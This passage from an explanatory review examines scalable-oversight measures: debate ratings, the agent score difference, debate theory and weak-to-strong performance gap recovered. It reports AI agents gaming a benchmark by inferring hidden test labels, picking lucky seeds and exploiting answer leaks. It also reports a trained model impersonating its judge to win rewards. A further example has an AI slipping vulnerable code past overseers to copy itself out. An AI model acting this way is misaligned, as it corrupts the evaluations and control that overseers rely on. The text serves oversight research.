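Engels and colleagues compared both ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public site that computes Elo ratings from people's votes on chatbot answers. They used this score as a rough measure of general ability. The thirteen models in the debate game scored from 1103 to 1377. On TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, more capable models were better judges, while the debaters' ability made little difference. On BoolQ, both ratings stayed mostly flat as general ability rose.

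They consider this promising because it suggests a capable judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters. But the finding is weaker than Khan and colleagues', in which stronger debaters made judges more accurate. In this game, that effect would appear as a falling opponent rating. The study may have been too small to show it. Each judge and debater met on only 20 questions per dataset, which gives a single win rate a standard error of about 10 points. Combining many pairs of models reduces this noise only partly, because every pair used the same 20 questions. A 4-point gain like the one Arnesen and colleagues found would be easy to miss.

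Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to predict success rates for larger gaps in ability. They imagined a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For example, a chain of two steps that each succeed 72% of the time succeeds 52% of the time. For a target 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% in the debate game with the best number of steps, compared with 50% for a single judge choosing at random.

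This estimate depends on several assumptions. The largest difference between any two models in the debate game was 274 points, so the 400-point gap lies outside the data. The calculation assumes that both ratings continue along straight lines without leveling off. The Elo formula also allows a weak judge's win rate to fall toward zero, although a judge who learns nothing can still get half the questions right by guessing. The calculation also treats the share of questions a judge gets right as the probability that oversight of a whole model succeeds. A judge who is right on 72% of questions might catch a dangerous model through repeated checks, or might miss the same kind of lie every time.

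### Projecting a trend to stronger models

A few data points establish little about models stronger than those tested. Suppose that debaters rated 0, 75 and 150 produce judge accuracies of 70%, 73% and 76%. A straight line predicts 100% accuracy for a debater rated 750. If we instead assume that the advantage of truth, measured in Elo points, grows linearly with the debater's rating, the prediction is 91%. A curve that flattens at 77% would also fit the data, because an accuracy measured on 400 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. The three forecasts are almost the same within the tested range, but they differ by up to 23 points at a rating of 750.

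The graph also has fewer separate models than points. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the underlying model predicted persuasiveness better than any of the methods for improving arguments. The 20 debaters are therefore closer to four groups, and a line through them may mostly reflect the differences between GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. Arnesen and colleagues judge the trend ambiguous among the GPT-4-level debaters, the ones closest to any stronger model. Their own trend avoids this problem because all its points come from one model during training, but for the same reason it can't show what a larger model would do.

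Stronger debaters might also behave differently. Arnesen and colleagues mention obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a case so long and complicated that its opponent can't show the judge the flaw in a way the judge can follow. While models are too weak to make such arguments, the honest side would have a steady advantage. That advantage could shrink once models learned to make them, and researchers couldn't predict this from the earlier trend.

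In the tournaments on reading tasks with verified quotes, making the debaters more persuasive did not generally make the judge less accurate, and in two of the studies it clearly made the judge more accurate. Researchers could test whether such a trend extends further by fitting it to older models, publishing a prediction for a newer one, and then running the debates. The prediction would also have to specify the judge, because a line fitted to GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts failed to rank two of Khan and colleagues' debaters correctly when people were the judges.

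## Paired simulations: whether a protocol rewards honesty

A developer who plans to train a model on a judge's verdicts needs to know whether the model would get more reward for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Researchers can estimate this without any training by having the same model argue for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, then comparing the rewards it would receive based on the judge's verdicts.

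Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues turned this comparison into a score in 2025 because they think judge accuracy is the wrong measure. Their main example is OpenTrust, the protocol in which the judge believes everything. In a quick test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and always did so when the researchers told it which answer was correct. OpenTrust would therefore be over 90% accurate with this model.

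### The agent score difference

Let *T* be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it. Let *F* be the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the same model has argued for that one instead. These correspond to the acceptance rates in the consultancy formulas above, with stated probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts. They come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1, and a gullible judge might give 0.9 to each answer in turn. The agent score difference (ASD) is

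ASD = log *T* − log *F*

with natural logarithms. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' example, a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive score means that the truth pays better, and a negative one means that lying does. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0. The model gains nothing by being honest.

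The logarithm becomes infinite if a judge gives an answer a probability of zero, so the researchers used a version based on the Brier score in their experiment. The formula they print simplifies to

ASD = 2(*T* − *F*)

which runs from −2 to 2 and is also zero for OpenTrust.

An unaided judge also has an ASD. This judge hears no argument, so *F* is 1 − *T*, and the score measures how much a model would gain by agreeing with the judge's existing opinion when that opinion is right. *F* is also 1 − *T* in a debate between two copies of a model that write at the same time, because the judge sees the same transcript whichever copy we are scoring.

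### How much it differs from accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept that the ASD is equivalent to a measure of judge accuracy in simultaneous debate, but argue that the two differ in consultancy. Some algebra that is not in their paper shows when this is true. By the earlier consultancy formula, if researchers assign the model the right answer half the time, the judge's average probability on the truth, *P*, is

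*P* = 1/2 + (*T* − *F*)/2

and therefore 2(*T* − *F*) = 4*P* − 2. With assigned sides, the printed Brier version is only a rescaling of *P*, and it ranks protocols in the same order. Earlier studies of assigned consultancy already contained this information. For instance, the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. If we treat each verdict as a probability of 0 or 1, *T* − *F* was 0.52 for debate and 0.08 for consultancy.

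The ASD does differ from accuracy when the model chooses its side, as in OpenTrust. The logarithmic version can also disagree with accuracy when the sides are assigned, as these four judges show:

| Judge | *T* | *F* | Average probability on the truth, assigned sides | ASD, Brier | ASD, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.29 |
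| Very suspicious | 0.2 | 0.05 | 57.5% | 0.3 | 1.39 |
| Discerning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.6 | 2.20 |

The suspicious judge puts slightly less probability on the truth than the judge in the second row, but its logarithmic ASD is almost five times as high. The logarithmic version depends on the ratio of *T* to *F*, and the suspicious judge finds true answers four times as believable as false ones, even though it finds both unlikely. The appropriate version depends on the reward developers would use. A model would have the larger incentive to be honest if its reward were the logarithm of the judge's probability, but not if it were the probability itself.

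The Brier version is also ambiguous, because the printed formula puts probabilities from two separate runs into one squared error. If each run gets its own squared error instead, the ASD becomes 2(1 − *F*)² − 2(1 − *T*)², which is not a rescaling of *P*. The example in the second row would then score 0.24 instead of 0.4. The two readings agree whenever *F* = 1 − *T*, which holds for the unaided judge and for simultaneous debate.

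### A test on school mathematics

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the score on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong answer to each one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku each argued with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 argued without one. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which never had a calculator, so the models that did had an advantage over it in tools as well as ability.

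The researchers tested four versions of debate and four of consultancy, varying the number of turns and who spoke when. They also tested Propaganda, meant as a simple model of RLHF, in which the judge reads one argument for one side and can't reply. The last column of the table uses the printed formula to convert each ASD to an average probability assigned to the truth.

| Protocol | ASD | Average probability on the truth |
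|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 81% |
| One-sided argument | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

Debate scored highest, and the researchers emphasize its lead over consultancy and the RLHF stand-in. It led consultancy by about 1.0 to 1.1 but led the unaided judge by only 0.13 to 0.19, or 3 to 5 percentage points on the average probability. Most of the lead over consultancy arose because consultancy harmed a judge who could already solve most of the problems. Debate closed about 17% to 25% of the gap between the unaided judge's score and the maximum ASD of 2. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much for this score as it did for accuracy.

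The researchers attribute consultancy's low score to the conversation, which they say gives the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. But the prompts also differed. The researchers told consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. They gave the models writing one-sided arguments the debaters' prompt, which said that an opponent would argue for the other answer. A model told to expect an opponent may argue more carefully, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the prompt.

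Longer debates did no better than short ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that, in theory, extra turns help only with harder problems than these. They describe the experiment as a small demonstration.

### Expected agent score

An ASD describes only the models that took part. To get some idea of how stronger models would behave, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues check whether the score rises with a model's skill, much as the tournaments did with Elo ratings. They measure skill by the expected agent score, the average reward a model would earn given how often it argues for each side:

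expected agent score = *q* log *T* + (1 − *q*) log *F*

Here *q* is the share of questions on which the model argues for the truth. Researchers can set it to one half, as in assigned consultancy, or let it depend on the incentive:

*q* = e^(ASD/β) ÷ (1 + e^(ASD/β))

β describes how weakly the model responds to rewards. When β is close to zero, the model almost always picks the side with the higher reward, and when β is very large, it picks almost at random. In the example with an ASD of 0.29, the model would argue for the truth 57% of the time if β were 1 and 95% of the time if β were 0.1. How often the model is honest therefore depends on β as well as the ASD.

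With β set to 1 and Brier scoring, the ASD rose with the expected agent score in all four versions of debate. The researchers see this as a replication of Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. In consultancy, the slopes of ASD against expected agent score ranged from −7.2 to +6.8, which suggests they are mostly noise. Each slope is based on only five combinations of model and tools.

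The positive slope for debate also comes largely from the definitions. In simultaneous debate *F* is 1 − *T*, so the ASD and the expected agent score both depend only on *T*. When the judge leans toward the truth on a question, raising *T* raises the ASD. It also raises the expected agent score, because the model mostly argues for the truth and earns more when it does. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring persuasiveness and accuracy in separate debates.

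### Lies on request

All these scores depend on models that lie because researchers tell them to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that their results assume current models can simulate honest and dishonest behavior reasonably well. But training can produce dishonesty that nobody asked for. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained on a judge's verdicts without an opponent learned to earn high rewards for wrong answers by inserting comments that impersonated the judge and by declaring that problems were flawed. A model only told to defend a wrong answer may never try such tricks, so *F* could be higher after training than in the simulation.

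The incentive to be honest can also change as the model learns. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a model that must decide whether a computer program has a bug. If it reports a bug, it has to supply an input on which the program fails. If it calls the program correct, it is rewarded as long as the tests find no bug, even if there is one. The paper compares two ways of rewarding bug reports. One gave a reward only when a checker confirmed the failure, and the other was a lottery with the same expected reward at the start. The two can lead to opposite results. With the checker, the model got better at finding real failures, so honest reports earned larger and larger rewards on average. With the lottery, it didn't improve. A score based on average rewards before training would not have distinguished the two.

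The ASD compares true answers with false ones, whereas honesty means saying what one believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difference with a football referee who trusts the linesmen and so can make an honest decision that is wrong. Rewarding truth normally encourages honesty too, since a model's best chance of being right is to report what it believes. But human evaluators' mistakes can reward dishonesty. Random mistakes may do no harm, because a model can't plan around them, but it can learn to exploit predictable ones.

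An average can hide predictable mistakes. Suppose a protocol has a Brier ASD of 1.5 on 95 questions and −1 on the other five. Its average is 1.375, about the same as debate's score in the experiment. A model that could recognize the five questions would do best by lying on them and telling the truth on the rest.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst scores instead of the average. They give the example of an AI that gets a single piece of vulnerable code past its overseers and uses it to copy itself out of the developer's control. But measuring the worst case is harder. If a failure affects 1% of questions, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. The lowest of 100 noisy scores may also be low by chance.

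### What debate theory asks for

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), wanted a stronger property than a positive average. They hoped that if lies are easier to refute than to tell, both debaters will be honest at every Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. They left it to experiments to test whether lies are easier to refute than to tell in any particular setting.

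One example shows why a weak judge might be enough. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers are below a million, and the judge can test only one number for primality. Alice also has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. She then splits that half in two, and they continue until a single number is left, after about 20 rounds. The judge tests that number and catches the lie, so Alice's best strategy is to give the right total from the start.

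This works only if Bob can find the half that contains the lie. Suppose Alice instead claims that a huge number has no factors, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that factors exist, but neither can find them. Bob therefore knows that Alice is lying but can't show the judge which part of the range contains a factor. This is an example of the obfuscated arguments mentioned earlier, and a simulation with a less inventive liar might never produce one.

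*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets a standard that a protocol must meet against every possible liar. If a claim is true, an honest debater with limited computing power must convince the judge with probability at least *c*, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false and the other side is honest, the judge must accept it with probability at most *s*. The standard requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it. In the notation used above, *T* is at least *c* and *F* is at most *s*, so *T* − *F* is at least *c* − *s* on every question and against every opponent. An experiment estimates the same difference for one prompted liar, averaged over a set of questions. The paper proves that some protocols meet the standard, but only for problems where the honest debater can write out a complete argument that a person could in principle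 check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol in which Bob estimates the probability that each part of Alice's argument is true, instead of having to find the lie. Alice can earn a reward by showing that an estimate is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob wins. The protocol succeeds if Alice answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. In July 2026, the researchers published a corrected proof after finding an error in the main theorem. The new proof applies to stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts rarely change the conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee holds on average, not for each question.

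The theorem also shows that a protocol can reward honesty reliably but only slightly. It guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures how sensitive each level is to errors. If ρ and *d* are both 4, this minimum is 1/1024, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training needs more debates to detect a smaller advantage, but being right is still the best strategy. A protocol with a low ASD may therefore still work, while a high ASD measured against a weak liar doesn't prove that a model will stay honest during training.

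In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantee to each question. Suppose Alice says two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, when in fact most don't. At least a quarter of the papers she relies on must then fail to support it, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she instead says 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses. The researchers prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. Like the earlier proofs, theirs takes human judgment as the standard of truth at the final step, so it doesn't protect against systematic human mistakes.

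A proof of this kind has to apply to models that people can train. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires that debaters with realistic limits on computing power can reach the honest equilibrium during training. Methods other than debate can also have such guarantees. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which rewards a model when its answers help to predict those of other models. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives models a higher reward. This guarantee is weaker than what Irving and colleagues hoped for, because it doesn't rule out dishonest equilibria.

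### Can one number describe a judge?

A judge can fail in more than one way, even when no one in the experiment is lying. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that researchers should report two scores. Invariance is how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a change of word order. Sensitivity is how often it changes its verdict after an edit that should matter, such as deleting "may" from a cautious scientific claim. The study tested models that judge whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, not oversight protocols. Three human annotators decided which edits mattered.

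The researchers set each of seven judges to an invariance of at least 0.90. At those settings, average invariance was 0.945 but average sensitivity was only 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.561, so it missed more than two in five of the changes that mattered. Llama 4 Scout had an invariance of 0.979 and a sensitivity of 0.093. On invariance alone, it would have ranked above Claude Haiku 4.5, whose invariance was 0.917.

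Chen and colleagues go further and claim that no single number can separate a sound judge from a broken one, but their proof doesn't support such a broad claim. They consider a judge that never changes its verdict, which has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one that always changes it, which has the reverse. A plain average gives both judges 0.5. The harmonic mean, which the F1 score also uses, gives both of them 0 and a perfect judge 1. But the harmonic mean can't show which fault a judge has. A judge with an invariance of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 gets 0.45, and so does a judge with the two scores swapped.

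The ASD has a similar limitation. It measures whether the judge responds to the difference between true and false cases, but not whether the judge also responds to length or tone. If researchers hold the honest and dishonest arguments to the same word limit, a judge that favors long arguments can still have a high ASD. A model trained on that judge's verdicts without the limit could learn to win by writing more. Researchers could test for this by rewriting the same arguments in different lengths and tones and reporting how far *T* and *F* each move.

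## Training experiments: performance gap recovered

Researchers use the agent score difference to predict what training would reward, based on a judge's verdicts. In weak-to-strong experiments, they actually train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, then measure how well the stronger model performs. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

### From weak labels to a score

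Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using pretrained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. It has four steps:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct labels for half of the data. This model is the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labels the other half, making some mistakes.
3. A larger pretrained model, the student, trains on the teacher's labels.
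4. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

All three models then take the same test, which has known answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does only as well as its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as a model trained on correct labels. This is the same ratio as the share of the gap closed by human judges, with a trained student in place of an assisted judge.

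A student can outperform the teacher whose labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which already gives a large model much of the ability the task requires, so the labels only have to specify the task. But training on the labels also pushes the student to copy the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of 0.

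### Three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues tested the method on 22 language datasets with yes-or-no labels, on chess puzzles, and on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies people prefer. Pretraining the largest models took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training | PGR as the student gets larger | What helped |
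|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 0.2 with very weak teachers, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, over 0.4 for some small gaps | Falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modeling | About 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | Roughly flat | Extra training on the chat text, without labels |

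Students almost always beat their teachers, but results were worst on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train chat models. The researchers concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

The largest improvement came from an extra term in the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss. Plain training pushes the student toward the teacher's label. The extra term pushes it toward its own current prediction, rounded to a firm yes or no. Together they act like a single target:

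target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's rounded prediction

Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, while the student's prediction rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the highest value in the study, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Training toward this target strengthens the student's disagreement with the teacher instead of weakening it. The value of α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student follows the teacher at the start.

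With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made smaller students slightly worse. It also used information that a real overseer might lack, because the researchers had balanced the two labels in every dataset and set the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counted as a yes. This balancing had little effect for most models and datasets but helped considerably in a few cases.

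### Mistakes that are easy to copy

PGR depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes, as well as how many. Burns and colleagues showed this by replacing the teacher's labels with artificial ones of the same accuracy. The student ended up far more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, because it could not learn to predict them, but it hardly improved on the teacher's predictions when it could easily reproduce them.

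In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into every question, so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

The students in the study were poor at imitating small models, and larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. A superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. A high PGR between two language models may therefore overstate what a human teacher would achieve.

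*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used its own measure of the student's gain instead of PGR and found consistently larger gains on tasks where the two models were less similar. Their similarity depended mostly on the task, so a method can look better or worse because of which datasets researchers choose.

Burns and colleagues also point out that the pretraining data for their student models probably included many of the tasks in some form, such as science questions on internet forums. Knowledge that appears in pretraining data may be easier to bring out than knowledge no one has written down.

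### Using debate to improve the teacher

In these experiments the teacher works alone, so researchers have tried using debate to improve its labels.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early version on SciQ, a set of science questions. Two auxiliary models debate each proposed answer, the weak model judges the debate, and its verdicts become the student's training labels.

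In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) use debate earlier, while the weak teacher is still learning. Copies of the strong model debate each example, and the weak model sees their arguments as it trains on correct labels. Because the arguments are long and hard for a small model to use, the researchers combine several weak models into one teacher. The strong model then trains on the combined labels. On OpenAI's language benchmarks, they report better results with this method than with existing approaches, and they conclude that debate could help weak-to-strong training.

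A combined method makes PGR harder to interpret, because debate can change the teacher's score as well as the student's. In this invented example, the ceiling is 80%:

| | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 70% |
| Student | 72% | 75% |
| PGR from the teacher that supplied the labels | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| PGR from the unaided teacher | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Debate improves both the teacher and the student here, yet the PGR falls if researchers measure it from the improved teacher. That version shows only how far the student got beyond the labels it received, while measuring from the unaided teacher shows the benefit of the whole procedure. Both are legitimate, but a paper has to state which one it uses.

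Whether debate helps a weak teacher may depend on how weak the teacher is. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of their 2026 experiments with proposers and critics, Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Weak-to-strong studies often use very small teachers to create a wide gap, and some of these teachers could fall below that level.

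### How errors grow in the ratio

PGR divides one difference by another, so it magnifies errors in the three accuracies. If the errors are independent and small compared with the gap, the standard error is approximately

standard error of PGR = √(*s*² + (1 − PGR)² × *w*² + PGR² × *c*²) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

where *s*, *w* and *c* are the standard errors of the student, the weak teacher and the ceiling. If each is 1 point and the PGR is 0.5, the square root is √1.5, or about 1.22. Dividing by a gap of 20 points gives about 0.06, and dividing by a gap of 5 points gives about 0.24. With the smaller gap, a 95% confidence interval around a PGR of 0.5 would run from about 0.02 to 0.98. The experiment would have established almost nothing, even though each accuracy was known to within a point or two.

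The three models usually answer the same test questions, so their errors tend to be correlated, and the formula may overstate the uncertainty from the choice of questions. But retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its accuracy, and a standard error based only on the number of test questions doesn't include that variation.

A small image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues shows the effect of the gap in real data. AlexNet, an image classifier that is right on 56.6% of the test images, supervised two stronger models:

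| Student | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The second student is more accurate but has the lower PGR, because its ceiling is much higher. Someone choosing a model to use would want the second one, but PGR measures how much of each model's potential the weak labels brought out. The test had 10,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The resulting standard error is about 0.08 for the first PGR and 0.03 for the second.

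Narrow gaps also distort average PGRs. Suppose a student gains 10 points on a task with a gap of 20 and loses 1 point on a task with a gap of 2. Its PGRs are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. Dividing the total gain by the total gap instead gives 9 ÷ 22, or 0.41. Burns and colleagues reported medians across their language datasets, which limits the influence of a few extreme ratios.

### A ceiling that is too low

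The ceiling depends on how the strong model was trained, and a different method might have raised it. The researchers may have tuned the model badly or had too few correct labels, or the test data may differ from the training data. Any of these problems lowers the ceiling and raises the PGR, just as a low expert ceiling raises the share of the gap closed by human judges. If the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 70%, lowering the ceiling from 80% to 72% raises the PGR from 0.50 to 0.83.

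Researchers who put much more effort into improving the student than the ceiling tend to report high scores. Burns and colleagues took care to avoid this in their reward-modeling experiments. Extra training on the chat text improved both the student and the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, so they gave the ceiling model the extra training too. The PGR still rose by 0.1 to 0.2, though the improvement would have looked larger against the old ceiling.

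A PGR above 1 normally means that the student beat the ceiling. That can happen by chance, or because the student's training method was better than the one used for the ceiling. It doesn't mean that the weak labels were better than the correct ones. A PGR below 0 normally means that the student did worse than its teacher. If the ceiling falls below the teacher, however, the sign reverses. With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling at 57% and a student at 55%, the PGR is −5 ÷ −3, or 1.67, even though the student is the least accurate of the three models. Researchers therefore need to report the three accuracies along with the ratio.

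*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) improves both the weak labels and the training questions, and reports a PGR of up to 1, the top of the scale, for some models on two mathematics benchmarks. Once a method reaches 1, PGR can't distinguish it from a better one unless the ceiling also rises.

The formula also leaves out the strong model's accuracy before it trains on the teacher's labels, which is the counterpart of the model-alone baseline for human judges. Burns and colleagues found that some chess students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without any training on puzzles. Their PGR could still be positive, because they beat their teachers. Suppose the teacher scores 40%, the student 50% and the ceiling 60%, but the strong model scored 55% before training. The PGR is 0.5, even though the weak supervision made the model worse.

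### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to automate this research by having AI agents look for training methods with a high PGR. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies is better. The test included questions from the same sources as the training data and from other sources.

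Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached a PGR of 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days for seven days would have spent 112. The agents also started with the researchers' code and were free to invent methods, whereas the researchers were adjusting existing ones. The comparison shows what the agents could do for a modest sum, but not how they would have performed against people with the same time and freedom.

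Giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore helped a great deal. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Even so, they reached almost triple the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and scored 0.68. Another estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, combined this estimate with the strong model's own predictions, and trained the student on the corrected labels. It scored 0.78.

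The researchers then applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming tasks that the agents had not used in their search. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Harmful |

The best method recovered 0.47 of the performance gap on programming, about half its score on chat but double the best human-tuned result on programming. The second method relied heavily on what the strong model could do without training, and the model was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

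In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, one of the agents' methods raised the score on a held-out evaluation by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it in the full report as the label-correcting method that scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the 0.97 method would perform on a production model. The researchers attribute the result to how they extracted the model's opinions, which were too weak to correct many labels. They tried only one simple way of asking for them.

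### What happens when a score becomes the target

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose a method. Scores on such data are biased upward even without cheating.

A simple example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.5, and each student's measured accuracy has an independent error of 1 point. All the methods share the same teacher and ceiling, so only the student's error varies. With a gap of 20 points, that error is 0.05 on the PGR scale, and the highest of the 100 scores will average about 0.63. With a gap of 5 points, the highest score will average about 1.0, so a search could seem to recover the full gap even though no method is better than the first one tried.

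The agents also found ways to raise the score that had little to do with learning from a weak teacher:

- They found patterns in the data that gave away the answers. In the mathematics task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one.
- They retrained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
- They used changes in their score to infer some of the hidden test labels.
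- In the programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, without consulting the teacher or the student.

None of the researchers had predicted these tactics. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others, and limiting the number of submissions helped only if the limit was extremely strict. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that used these tactics. The researchers used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit, and kept the other two tasks for testing.

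Testing on questions from a different source did not reliably expose the shortcuts, because some of the patterns in the mathematics and programming data appeared in those questions too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

People can also overfit to a test. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end. They also found that stopping the student's training when it was most accurate on the true test labels raised the PGR on the language datasets by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. They reported this as a diagnostic rather than a method, because an overseer without those labels couldn't do it.

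An automated search has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The agents never saw the correct labels directly, but each PGR they received was calculated from those labels. Someone supervising a superhuman model would have no such score to guide the search, so the transfer results are more informative than the PGR of 0.97.

The score of 0.97 shows that, for this pair of small models and this chat dataset, some method can bring the student almost level with training on correct labels. The mathematics result makes it unlikely that luck or leaked test labels explain all of that success. But the score doesn't measure how much the teacher contributed. The study allowed methods that draw mainly on the strong model's own knowledge, and one method with a PGR of 0.93 rewarded the student for giving consistent answers when the order of the two replies was swapped. That may be a good way to train a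 model, but its success is weaker evidence that people could steer a model that knows more than they do.

### A different percentage in August

Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026 also reports the share of a gap that AI agents closed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. For each benchmark, they calculated

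closed fraction = (trained model − untrained model) ÷ (1 − untrained model)

where 1 is a perfect score. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behavior.

These figures can't be compared with April's 0.97, because both ends of the scale are different. PGR measures progress from the weak teacher's score to the score of the strong model trained on correct labels, while the closed fraction measures progress from the untrained strong model's score to 100%. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong model scores 65% before training, 78% after training with the teacher's supervision, and 80% after training on correct labels. The PGR is then 18 ÷ 20, or 0.90, but the closed fraction is 13 ÷ 35, or 0.37.

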